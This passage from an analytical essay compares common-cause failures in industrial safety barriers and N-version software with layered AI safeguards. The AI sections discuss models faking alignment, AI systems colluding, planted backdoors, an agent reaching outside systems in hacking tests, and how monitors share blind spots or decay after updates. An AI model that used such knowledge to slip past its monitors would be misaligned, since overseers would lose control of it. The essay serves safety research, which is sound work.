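| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Level, pressure, temperature and flow transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

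Every suggested value is at least twice the one it replaces. The journal version of the study, *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* (2016), also reports that the new values are higher than those in many other data sources. Since the risk cannot fall below β*q*, designers who used the old values underestimated that minimum by at least half.

The new values also involve a good deal of judgement. For level transmitters, the researchers found 54 dormant failures, 13 of them in three shared events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Treating every shared event as the loss of two transmitters gives 13%. A third method, which also uses the size of the group at risk, gives 18%, but the researchers had to assume groups of nine because the records did not show the actual sizes. They settled on 15% for all transmitters. They also counted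 valves that failed together in different parts of a plant, even when neither backed up the other, so the simplest estimates are too high for redundant pairs.

An average β may also be a poor guide to any particular facility. For shutdown valves, the estimates ranged from 5% at one facility to 40% at another. At one facility, all dormant fire damper failures were shared, while others had no shared failures for some types of equipment.

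Many shared failures began before the equipment went into service. Hauge and colleagues attribute 45% of the shared failures of shutdown valves to design, 35% to operation, maintenance and modification, and 20% to the environment, though these figures depend partly on their own weighting. Nineteen valves closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed. Another 11 were designed to spring open when they lost power but were installed where valves needed to spring shut. Six closed late because temperature changes had altered the viscosity of the hydraulic oil.

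Maintenance crews are supposed to keep barriers working, but they also spread faults from one barrier to another. In one case, an error in a written test procedure led crews to miscalibrate at least one gas detector and possibly ten more. In another, an operator who had worked on a system that sprays water on fires forgot to turn the nitrogen pressure back on, so no water could pass through the valves.

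Other components failed together because they were in the same place. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed to close in the same test, and stiff shafts and a need for lubrication were noted. In seven other events, pressure safety valves near one another failed together, and no cause was recorded.

The nuclear industry has had more serious cases. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry power plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The sealing foam caught fire, and the fire damaged the cables of many safety systems, including some that were supposed to back each other up. The shared cause can also come from outside the plant. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the power grid, and its backup diesel generators started as intended. The tsunami that followed flooded nearly every generator or the switchboards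 that distributed its power.

### Programs written by different people

Barriers that don't share a physical cause of failure, such as a fire, a flood or a careless technician, might be expected to fail independently. Software engineers applied this idea in N-version programming, a method proposed in the 1970s. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the output that the majority produce. A mistake in one version should do no harm, because the others are unlikely to contain it.

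*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work. The experimenters accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests, and they used different tests for each program to avoid removing the same mistakes from all of them. They accepted 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, ran each on the same million random cases, and compared the results with those of a separate reference program.

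Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times in the million cases, but this happened 1,255 times. In more than half of those cases at least three programs failed, and in two cases eight did. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

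The common faults the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain them. Experience did not prevent them either, as the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

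The experiment covered only one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence will overstate the reliability of N-version programming, and that designers of systems on which lives depend should wait for more evidence. They did not conclude that the technique is useless. For decades, only a small group of safety engineers worked on the question, because writing every program several times was expensive. The question now has more practical importance because language models write programs cheaply and, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification.

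### Hard cases

Knight and Leveson ran their tests in 1984. Before they had published the results, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a theoretical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. The paper starts from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others. It measures the difficulty of each input *x* by θ(*x*), the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on *x*.

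Now pick two programs at random. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(*x*), and since neither programmer influenced the other, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = *p*² + variance of θ

Here *p*, the average of θ, is the failure rate of a single program chosen at random. The second step follows from the definition of variance. Because variance is never negative, the average rate at which two programs fail together is at least *p*², the rate for independent programs. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

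The same algebra works for layers of protection. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, and a layer fails on 1% of the easy cases and 91% of the hard ones. It then fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1, or 10% of all cases. Two such layers would fail together on 1% of cases if they were independent, but they fail together on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or about 8.3%. The formula gives the same result, since *p*² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0729.

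Once the first layer has failed, the case is almost certainly a hard one, so the second layer has an 83% chance of failing too. Adding a third layer lowers the rate at which all the layers fail to about 7.5%. It would take 25 layers in total to get below the 1% that two independent layers would achieve. This can happen even if the layers share no component, author or location.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a milder case. They supposed that almost 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and that each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail, so that an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Under their model, bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough if versions failed independently. They had no field data on how difficulty varies and chose this distribution because it seemed reasonable,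 so 17 is only an illustration.

When several versions of a program vote on an answer, adding versions can make the result less reliable. If more than half of all versions would fail on some inputs, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs. By contrast, any one barrier in a row can stop the accident, so an extra barrier at worst leaves the calculated risk unchanged.

Independence seemed a natural assumption because it had worked well for hardware engineers. The abstract of *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this success depended on parts wearing out physically, and that independence does not immediately follow for software. Two pumps of the same make wear out at different times, but conditions that expose a shared design mistake in one will also expose it in the other.

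### Separation, diversity and staggered testing

Engineers can reduce common-cause failures by removing root causes or by weakening the coupling between components. A sand filter and better training for the people who calibrate instruments remove root causes. Engineers can't prevent snow or change the acidity of an oil field, so for causes like these they can only weaken the coupling.

The usual checklists give an idea of how much this achieves. In Hauge and colleagues' checklist, the user starts from the industry average and goes through a list of weighted possible causes. An unaddressed cause counts three times its normal weight, and one with a well-documented remedy counts a tenth. In their worked example, several good measures lower the β of a plant's shutdown valves only from 12% to 9.5%. The researchers assume that no defence reduces β to zero.

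Separation means putting distance or a wall between components so that one fire or flood cannot reach them all. It would have helped at Browns Ferry. The distance must be greater than the reach of the cause, and even a remote building may depend on a switchboard in the basement. Separation also does nothing about design mistakes, so the 19 valves with bad hydraulic connections would have been just as slow on 19 different platforms.

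Diversity means performing the same function in different ways, such as measuring a tank's level with both a float and a radar gauge. It is the natural answer to design mistakes, but Eckhardt and Lee's argument shows that it has to make different inputs hard for different versions. Their result applies to versions that come from the same population, for which the same inputs are hard. The follow-up paper *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to teams that deliberately use different methods and finds that this makes simultaneous failures less likely.

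In the example with easy and hard cases, suppose the second layer also fails on 10% of cases, but its hard cases are a different tenth. Each group of hard cases then adds 0.1 × 0.91 × 0.01, or about 0.09%, to the rate at which both layers fail together. The remaining 80% of cases add very little, so the total is about 0.2%, compared with 1% if the failures were independent. An engineer choosing a second layer should therefore ask whether it copes with the cases that defeat the first, and may reasonably prefer one that does to one with a better average score.

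Superficial differences do not bring this benefit. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment in which the programmers worked from specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three, so any misunderstanding of the problem could appear in all of them. Diversity can also lead to new errors in a plant, because with more types of device, technicians work on each type less often and know it less well. Hauge and colleagues consider diversity valuable for level measurement, where no single principle suits every mixture of liquids, and of more limited use for valves and pressure transmitters.

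Staggered testing means checking redundant components on different dates, preferably with different people. If one technician calibrates both of the depot's sensors on the same afternoon with a faulty instrument, both will be wrong until the next test. If a colleague tests the second sensor months later with another instrument, the sensors are less likely to share the same error, and the colleague may notice that their readings differ. Staggering does not help if both technicians follow the same mistaken procedure.

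It also depends on somebody asking, after each failure, whether the other components have the same problem. The Norwegian reviews found that this often did not happen. Crews replaced broken detectors with similar ones without further analysis. When a valve closed too slowly, they sometimes operated it repeatedly until it was fast enough, then put it back into service. The six fire dampers on the shared air inlet failed together, then did so again two years later, and the records contain no definite cause for either failure.

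## Causes of failure that AI safeguards share

AI safeguards may share causes of failure just as valves and gas detectors do. Dung and Mai warn that layered safeguards could then protect much less than they appear to. The argument has three premises:

1. AI companies rely on several layers of safeguards, because no single one is dependable enough.
2. Several layers protect much better than one only if they tend to fail on different occasions.
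3. Many of the layers share causes of failure.

If all three are true, the layers together give less protection than their number suggests.

Companies rely on layers of safeguards, with good reason. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted a bad behaviour in a model, to appear only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training together did not remove it. But a company that endorses layers may not use all of them everywhere, as in the hacking tests in which Claude reached other organisations' real systems.

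The second premise follows from the arithmetic of common-cause failure, since a shared cause sets a minimum risk that extra layers cannot reduce. For two layers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is zero if the layers fail independently and positive if one layer's failure makes the other's more likely. Two layers cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. With failure rates of 10% and 5%, they fail together 0.5% of the time if they are independent, and at most 5% of the time if they are not.

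The second premise also needs qualifying, because in the formula joint failures depend on how often each layer fails as well as on how correlated the failures are. A more accurate layer can therefore be the better choice even if its mistakes overlap more with the other layer's.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai, whose paper first appeared in 2025 and came out in conference proceedings in July 2026, knew of no earlier study devoted to which AI safety techniques fail in the same conditions. They compared seven techniques. Two are the usual forms of alignment training, with feedback either from people or from an AI system that follows written principles. The others are:

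- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge and training rewards the winner.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and developers then train those systems to reproduce the combined result.
- Representation engineering, which finds the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
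- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether each of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Alignment training generalises dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
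| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
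| Developers cannot or will not bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification |

They left three of the 49 combinations open: debate's cost, and whether Scientist AI would withstand extreme capabilities or collusion. They reached their verdicts by reasoning from published research and from how each technique works. For example, human feedback may fail when checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, because people cannot reward a model for true statements if they cannot tell which are true. Human feedback is safe from collusion between AI systems because only people give it.

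The techniques that need the fewest resources share the most causes of failure. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have matching verdicts on all seven conditions, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this to a shared training method, in which developers first train a model on a large amount of text and then adjust its behaviour with examples and feedback.

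Scientist AI has only one definite weakness, and amplification and representation engineering have two each. But Scientist AI and amplification are expensive, and Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained by amplification. Some techniques may also be hard to combine. Debate and amplification are based on the assumption that a model acquires its abilities and values in the same process, but current models acquire most of their abilities first. Dung and Mai see particular promise in adding representation engineering to debate, because at least one of the two should work under each of the seven conditions except dangerous generalisation.

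This analysis is the judgement of two people, who call it highly exploratory. The table can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate, because a "non-negligible" chance could be 2% or 60%. The table and the text are also inconsistent in places. For example, the table rates amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both.

A more important limit is that all seven techniques shape the model itself. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and evaluations, which they consider promising additions because these differ so much from the seven. In the bow-tie for the software agent, all seven would go in the hazard box. Their overlap is a reason to expect more demands on the barriers, but it does not show that the barriers will fail together.

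### What the other layers can share

The safeguards outside the model can also share causes of failure, most obviously when they run on the same model. A company might use one model to write its software, defend it and test it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares this arrangement with Knight and Leveson's experiment and describes it as worse, because the students in the experiment only had a similar education, while here a single model does all three jobs. If the model misses a flaw when it writes the code, it may also miss it when it tests the code.

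Safeguards can also depend on the same assumption. Suppose a monitor reads an agent's written reasoning, an engineer relies on the agent's explanation of a code change, and a pre-release test searches the reasoning for signs of deception. All three rest on the assumption that what the model writes reflects what it does. If a newer model does more of its thinking without writing it down, all three weaken at once.

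Third, the company may approve every layer with the same evaluation. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 rules that block an agent's action if its text matches a dangerous pattern. The rules missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in a collection that their developers had used to find and fill gaps, but 52.9% in a collection on other subjects, such as cloud permissions and databases. If a company also tuned its classifier and monitor on the first collection, every layer would look good, but they might all have gaps in the same places.

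Safeguards can also fail together because they share infrastructure or credentials. If one administrator's password controls the monitor, the logs and the agent's permissions, anyone who obtains it can disable all three. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which a later section examines, also involved a shared service. Suppliers can also change a safeguard without telling the customer. Yang requested one version of Claude as a judge and got an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had answered. In the same way, a company that chose two different models as monitors could end up using one model for both.

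Finally, the same people may build the layers to the same deadline. If one small team builds the classifier, the monitor and the tests for both, none of them will cover a threat the team didn't think of. If the model arrives late and the release date stays fixed, there is less time to check every layer.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured some of this overlap, mostly by giving many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

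Kim and colleagues found that two models agreed more in their errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after the researchers controlled for these similarities.

This measure does not apply directly to monitors. A monitor that can only allow or block an action can be wrong about a dangerous action only by allowing it, so two monitors that both fail always make the same mistake. The relevant measure for monitors is how often both fail on the same action.

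Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this bias more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, where nine models marked the written answers of 39 models without a key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model's only 67%.

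Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. If the same is true of monitoring, a monitor will be most lenient towards the agents most similar to it. In a separate comparison of 130 models, errors became more alike as capabilities increased, even between models from different developers. They caution that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish what caused the correlation they found.

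Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. To express what such a panel is worth, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges:

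*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the effective number is about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports 2.2 for nine somewhat older models from seven families. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. People disagreed a lot on a third of the items, so some of these "errors" are debatable, but a test on pairs of responses gave almost the same effective number.

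Correlations between pairs can still understate the risk that a larger group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems and found 17 problems, or 5.2%, that every model failed. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicts about 2.1%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise comparison, but the result gives companies with more than two layers a reason to count joint failures directly.

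These studies are less discouraging for barriers than for panels that vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and this is the relevant figure for a row of barriers, because any one of them can stop an action. But any barrier can also raise a false alarm, so a company that let each of 15 monitors halt the work would get little done.

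### Hard cases or shared training

Judges' errors overlap partly because some cases are hard for every judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Estimates of how much difficulty contributes vary widely. Kohli attributes 7% to 14% of the nine-judge panel's shortfall on the main task to difficulty. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the correlation between judges of agents' actions to difficulty, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses.

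The right remedy depends on why two monitors fail together. If they fail because they were trained similarly, a monitor with different training may help. If they fail because some dangerous commands look exactly like harmless ones, another monitor will probably miss those commands too. The company then needs a safeguard that works without telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, such as a network restriction.

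There is only weak evidence that choosing a monitor from another company helps prevent shared failures. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, and read the models' verdicts with probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

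Hossain and colleagues found that errors differed more between strong and weak models than between models from different companies. Errors by the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models made many more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

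A probe that reads a model's internal activity can be more accurate than the model's written answers without being a more independent check. In the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, probes reduced the rate at which two models accepted the same false claim, from 13.3% to 9.1%. The whole improvement came from greater accuracy, because the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. An AI company that adds such a probe to its monitors can expect fewer misses, but it should not count the probe as independent without testing it.

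Testing for shared mistakes is difficult in daily use, when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by presenting each claim along with its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they have certainly made a mistake together. The method cannot detect when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it finds the fewest shared mistakes in models that have learned to be consistent.

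### Layers that cover each other's gaps

Yang's study comes closest to testing a company's actual safeguards, because it measured how layers fail together on actions an agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The layers were 174 rules and four language models acting as judges. Of the 1,119 actions, 560 were dangerous enough to block.

| Pair of layers | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
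|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The result for the two judges corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 in the formula for two layers. Adding the second judge is still useful because it halves the number of misses. But adding the rules instead cuts misses to an eighth, even though the rules are less accurate than either judge. Yang calculates that two judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, depending on the pair and on whether asking a human to review an action counts as a miss. The rules and one judge are equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

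Layers therefore protect less than their number suggests when they are all AI judges, but this is barely true of a judge combined with fixed rules. A layer's score by itself is a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but did not improve the stack as a whole, because the judges already caught almost everything the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that three judges had missed.

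However, layers of different kinds are not always independent. On a third-party dataset where every layer missed most of the dangerous actions, Yang found that the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster type of automated judge, and found that the language models also made nearly all the errors that one such judge made confidently.

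Safeguards with different names can still have the same weaknesses. Researchers proposed unlearning, training meant to remove knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training. Goel and colleagues note that the two methods later turned out to work in much the same way.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found two safeguards that do complement each other. They trained small language models from scratch after removing documents on biology that might help somebody make a weapon. The filtered models knew little about the subject but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted learning the removed material when later trained on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

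The other safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. These models did badly on questions about dangerous biology even when the prompt contained the answer. Further training could undo circuit breaking, even when the new text was harmless, but harmless training did not weaken filtering at all. Each safeguard worked in a situation where the other failed. No combination held up when a model was both trained further and given a helpful document. A third measure, training on deliberately false biology, brought no clear benefit.

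### From misuse to loss of control

The biology experiments concern misuse, in which an outsider wants knowledge that the developer can try to keep out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works because such knowledge is precise and appears in a small share of the training documents. They do not expect it to work for tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. In two other studies, filtering out toxic and other harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, possibly because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

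Finishing tasks by forbidden means reflects an agent's propensities rather than its knowledge, so there may be no set of training documents whose removal would prevent it. Developers could perhaps filter out knowledge that would help an agent escape control, such as descriptions of their monitoring systems. But an agent with a search tool might still find those descriptions, just as the filtered models used biology texts in their prompts.

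Yang's measurements are more relevant to loss of control, because Yang assumes that something has already gone wrong with the agent and tests only whether the layers stop its actions. But the measurements cover single actions, and a monitor in use may have to recognise harm that an agent spreads over many harmless-looking steps. The actions also came from fixed collections, and nobody adapted them to get past the layers. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. A later section considers whether an agent could plan around its safeguards in this way. If it could, the rules might lose much of the independence that made them useful in the test.

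## Barriers that fail unnoticed between demands

The calculations for the fuel depot gave its automatic shut-off a fixed 1 in 10 probability of failure on demand. Failures that happen long before the demand account for much of such a probability. If a pump that runs all day breaks down, the staff notice within minutes. But the shut-off may do nothing for years, and a valve rusted open looks the same as one ready to close. This is a dormant failure, the kind the SINTEF researchers counted in maintenance records.

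A proof test is a periodic test to reveal dormant failures. For the shut-off, a technician might trigger the high-level sensor and check that the valve closes fully. If it doesn't, the crew repairs it, and the barrier starts the next interval in working order.

A bypass is the deliberate, supposedly temporary disabling of a barrier. Crews often need one to test or repair equipment without stopping the plant. The people who set it know about it, but the next shift may not, and it can then go as unnoticed as a rusted valve.

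### How the test interval sets the failure probability

Suppose the shut-off suffers dormant failures at a constant average rate λ, and the crew tests it at intervals of τ. Just after a test, it works. The probability that it has failed by a time *t* later is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* as long as λ*t* is small. If a demand is equally likely at any moment in the interval, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average of λ*t* between 0 and τ:

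PFD ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λ*t* d*t* = λτ/2

The 2 appears because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests, and then stays hidden for half an interval.

If a valve has one dormant failure in ten years, λ is 0.1 per year. Yearly tests then give a PFD of 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%, and tests every two years give about 10%. (Without the approximation, the figures are 4.8% and 9.4%.) Testing twice as often therefore lowers the PFD as much as buying a valve that fails half as often.

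The formula holds only if the test finds every dormant failure, the crew repairs each one at once, and the test itself leaves nothing broken. If a test finds only a fraction *c* of the failures, and the rest remain until a complete overhaul every *T* years, the formula becomes:

PFD ≈ *c*λτ/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*T*/2

Suppose a yearly test finds 80% of the failures and the overhaul comes every ten years. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then 14%, with 4% from failures the test can find and 10% from failures that stay hidden until the overhaul. Testing weekly would remove nearly all of the 4% but none of the 10%.

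The timing of tests also affects how often barriers that back each other up fail together. If a crew tests two such shut-offs on the same day each year, their average probability of being down together is (λτ)²/3, or 0.33%, which is higher than the 0.25% found by multiplying their individual averages of 5%. Both are most likely to be down late in the interval, so the time since the last test makes their failures coincide more often, as difficulty does in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Staggering the tests by six months lowers the probability to about 0.21%.

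### Bhopal: several protections out of service together

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid that reacts with water. The reaction heated the liquid, the rising pressure opened a relief valve, and gas escaped over the city and killed several thousand people. Indian investigators thought the water came from pipes that workers were washing. Union Carbide maintained that a worker had let it in deliberately.

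The plant had several protections against such a release. A refrigeration unit should have kept the liquid cold enough to slow any reaction, but managers had shut it down in June, and staff had removed the coolant. Without refrigeration, the tank was always warmer than its alarm temperature, so the alarm could no longer warn of a reaction. A scrubber, which neutralises gas with caustic soda, was on standby. A flare should have burned whatever got past the scrubber, but workers had removed a corroded section of the pipe leading to it. The plant's water jets could not reach the top of the stack, where the gas came out.

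Some of these outages were connected. The plant had stopped producing the chemical in October, and an idle unit seemed to need less protection, even though the tank was still full. The scrubber and flare were also too small for a release on this scale, so restoring them might only have reduced the harm, not prevented it. India's official scientific report of 1985 partly blamed the needless storage of such a large quantity, which is a problem with the hazard itself rather than with the barriers.

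### Piper Alpha: fire pumps set to manual

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, a crew started a pump without knowing that its relief valve had been removed for maintenance. Flammable liquid leaked out and exploded, the fire spread to gas pipelines, and 167 men died.

The Piper Alpha oil platform had diesel pumps that could start automatically in a fire and draw seawater for its sprinklers. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, found that the pumps were set to manual on the evening of the fire. The crew switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, because a pump that started suddenly might suck a diver towards its intake. Someone therefore had to reach the pumps to start them, and two men died after setting out through the smoke to do so.

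The crew had a good reason for this bypass but used it far more widely than that reason required. A 1983 audit had recommended leaving the pumps on automatic unless divers were working near the intakes, but the platform had not adopted the advice. In summer, divers could be in the water for twelve hours a day, and on those days the automatic start was unavailable half the time, however reliable the pumps were. An engineer has to add the fraction of time under bypass to λτ/2, and here that fraction would have been much larger than λτ/2.

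The sprinklers had a dormant failure as well. Tests had shown that scale had blocked many of the nozzles in one part of the platform, so the water might not have controlled the fire even if the pumps had started.

### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and an inoperable switch

The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005 began with an overfilled tank much like the one in the earlier examples. The official account of its causes is the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a joint report from Britain's safety and environmental regulators. At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December, the level on the control room display stopped rising, although gasoline was still flowing into the tank. Three alarms relied on the same gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch near the top should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it also failed. By 5:37 the tank was overflowing. More than 250,000 litres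 escaped before the vapour exploded. Over 40 people were injured, and nobody died.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor, who never properly identified the cause. The supervisors logged only some of these faults. The people who dealt with the fault knew about it, but neither the operations manager nor anyone else who could have ordered a proper repair knew how often it happened.

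The switch failed because its test lever could disable it. To test the alarm circuit, a technician raised the lever to set off the alarm and then returned it to the horizontal. The lever could also move below the horizontal because the same model could detect low levels, but on this tank that position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in place. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they didn't fit it. After periodic tests, they left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

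The proof test caused the dormant failure. λτ/2 rests on the assumption that a barrier works just after a test, which was false here, and more frequent testing would not have helped. Somebody had to check where the technician had left the lever. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

The tank's switch from the 1980s could not be tested, so the lever on its 2004 replacement was meant as an improvement. The operator's safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, such a review would typically have considered whether the testing procedure had to change. The depot's auditors had checked whether management systems existed, but not whether staff used them or whether they worked.

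### Decay that follows changes

Unlike valves, which corrode over time, software does not wear out. A monitor that reads the same kind of text from the same model should work as well next year as it does today. It stops working when something around it changes, such as the model, the log format, or the tools the model uses. PSA makes a similar point about oil platforms, where staffing, production and the assumptions behind the barriers all change during operation. The number of changes since an AI safeguard was last tested therefore matters more than the number of months.

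An illustration with invented figures shows how much. Suppose each change to a model or its software has a probability *p* of silently blinding the monitor. After *k* changes, the monitor is blind with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. If the company tests it after every *n* evenly spaced changes, just before the next one, the average share of time for which it is down is:

(1/*n*) × the sum of [1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*] for *k* = 1 to *n*

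Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 5%. The monitor is then down about 24% of the time if the company tests it every ten changes, and about 7% if it tests every two. A fixed test calendar becomes less protective as changes speed up. If the company makes one change a month and tests every three months, the monitor is down 10% of the time. If it starts making a change every week and keeps the same test schedule, that rises to 29%.

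Testing after every change still leaves 5%, because the monitor may fail to detect problems between the change and the test. A software company can do better by testing each change on a copy of the system before releasing it, whereas a refinery has no duplicate plant for testing a new valve.

### Monitors tuned to an older model

The probability that a change to a model will stop a monitor from working depends on the change. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the internal activity of two small open-weight models to detect, for example, harmful requests or personal information, then altered the models and retested the unaltered probes.

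Duan scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a probe that ended below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update to the model | Probes with a large drop | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|
| Compression (storing the weights less precisely) | 1–3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) | 43% | 14% |
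| Fine-tuning a compressed model | 54% | 14% |

The results also varied with what the probes detected. Across all updates, 57% of tests of probes for personal information showed a large drop, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones. A single figure for "a model update", like the 5% in the illustration, would hide both differences.

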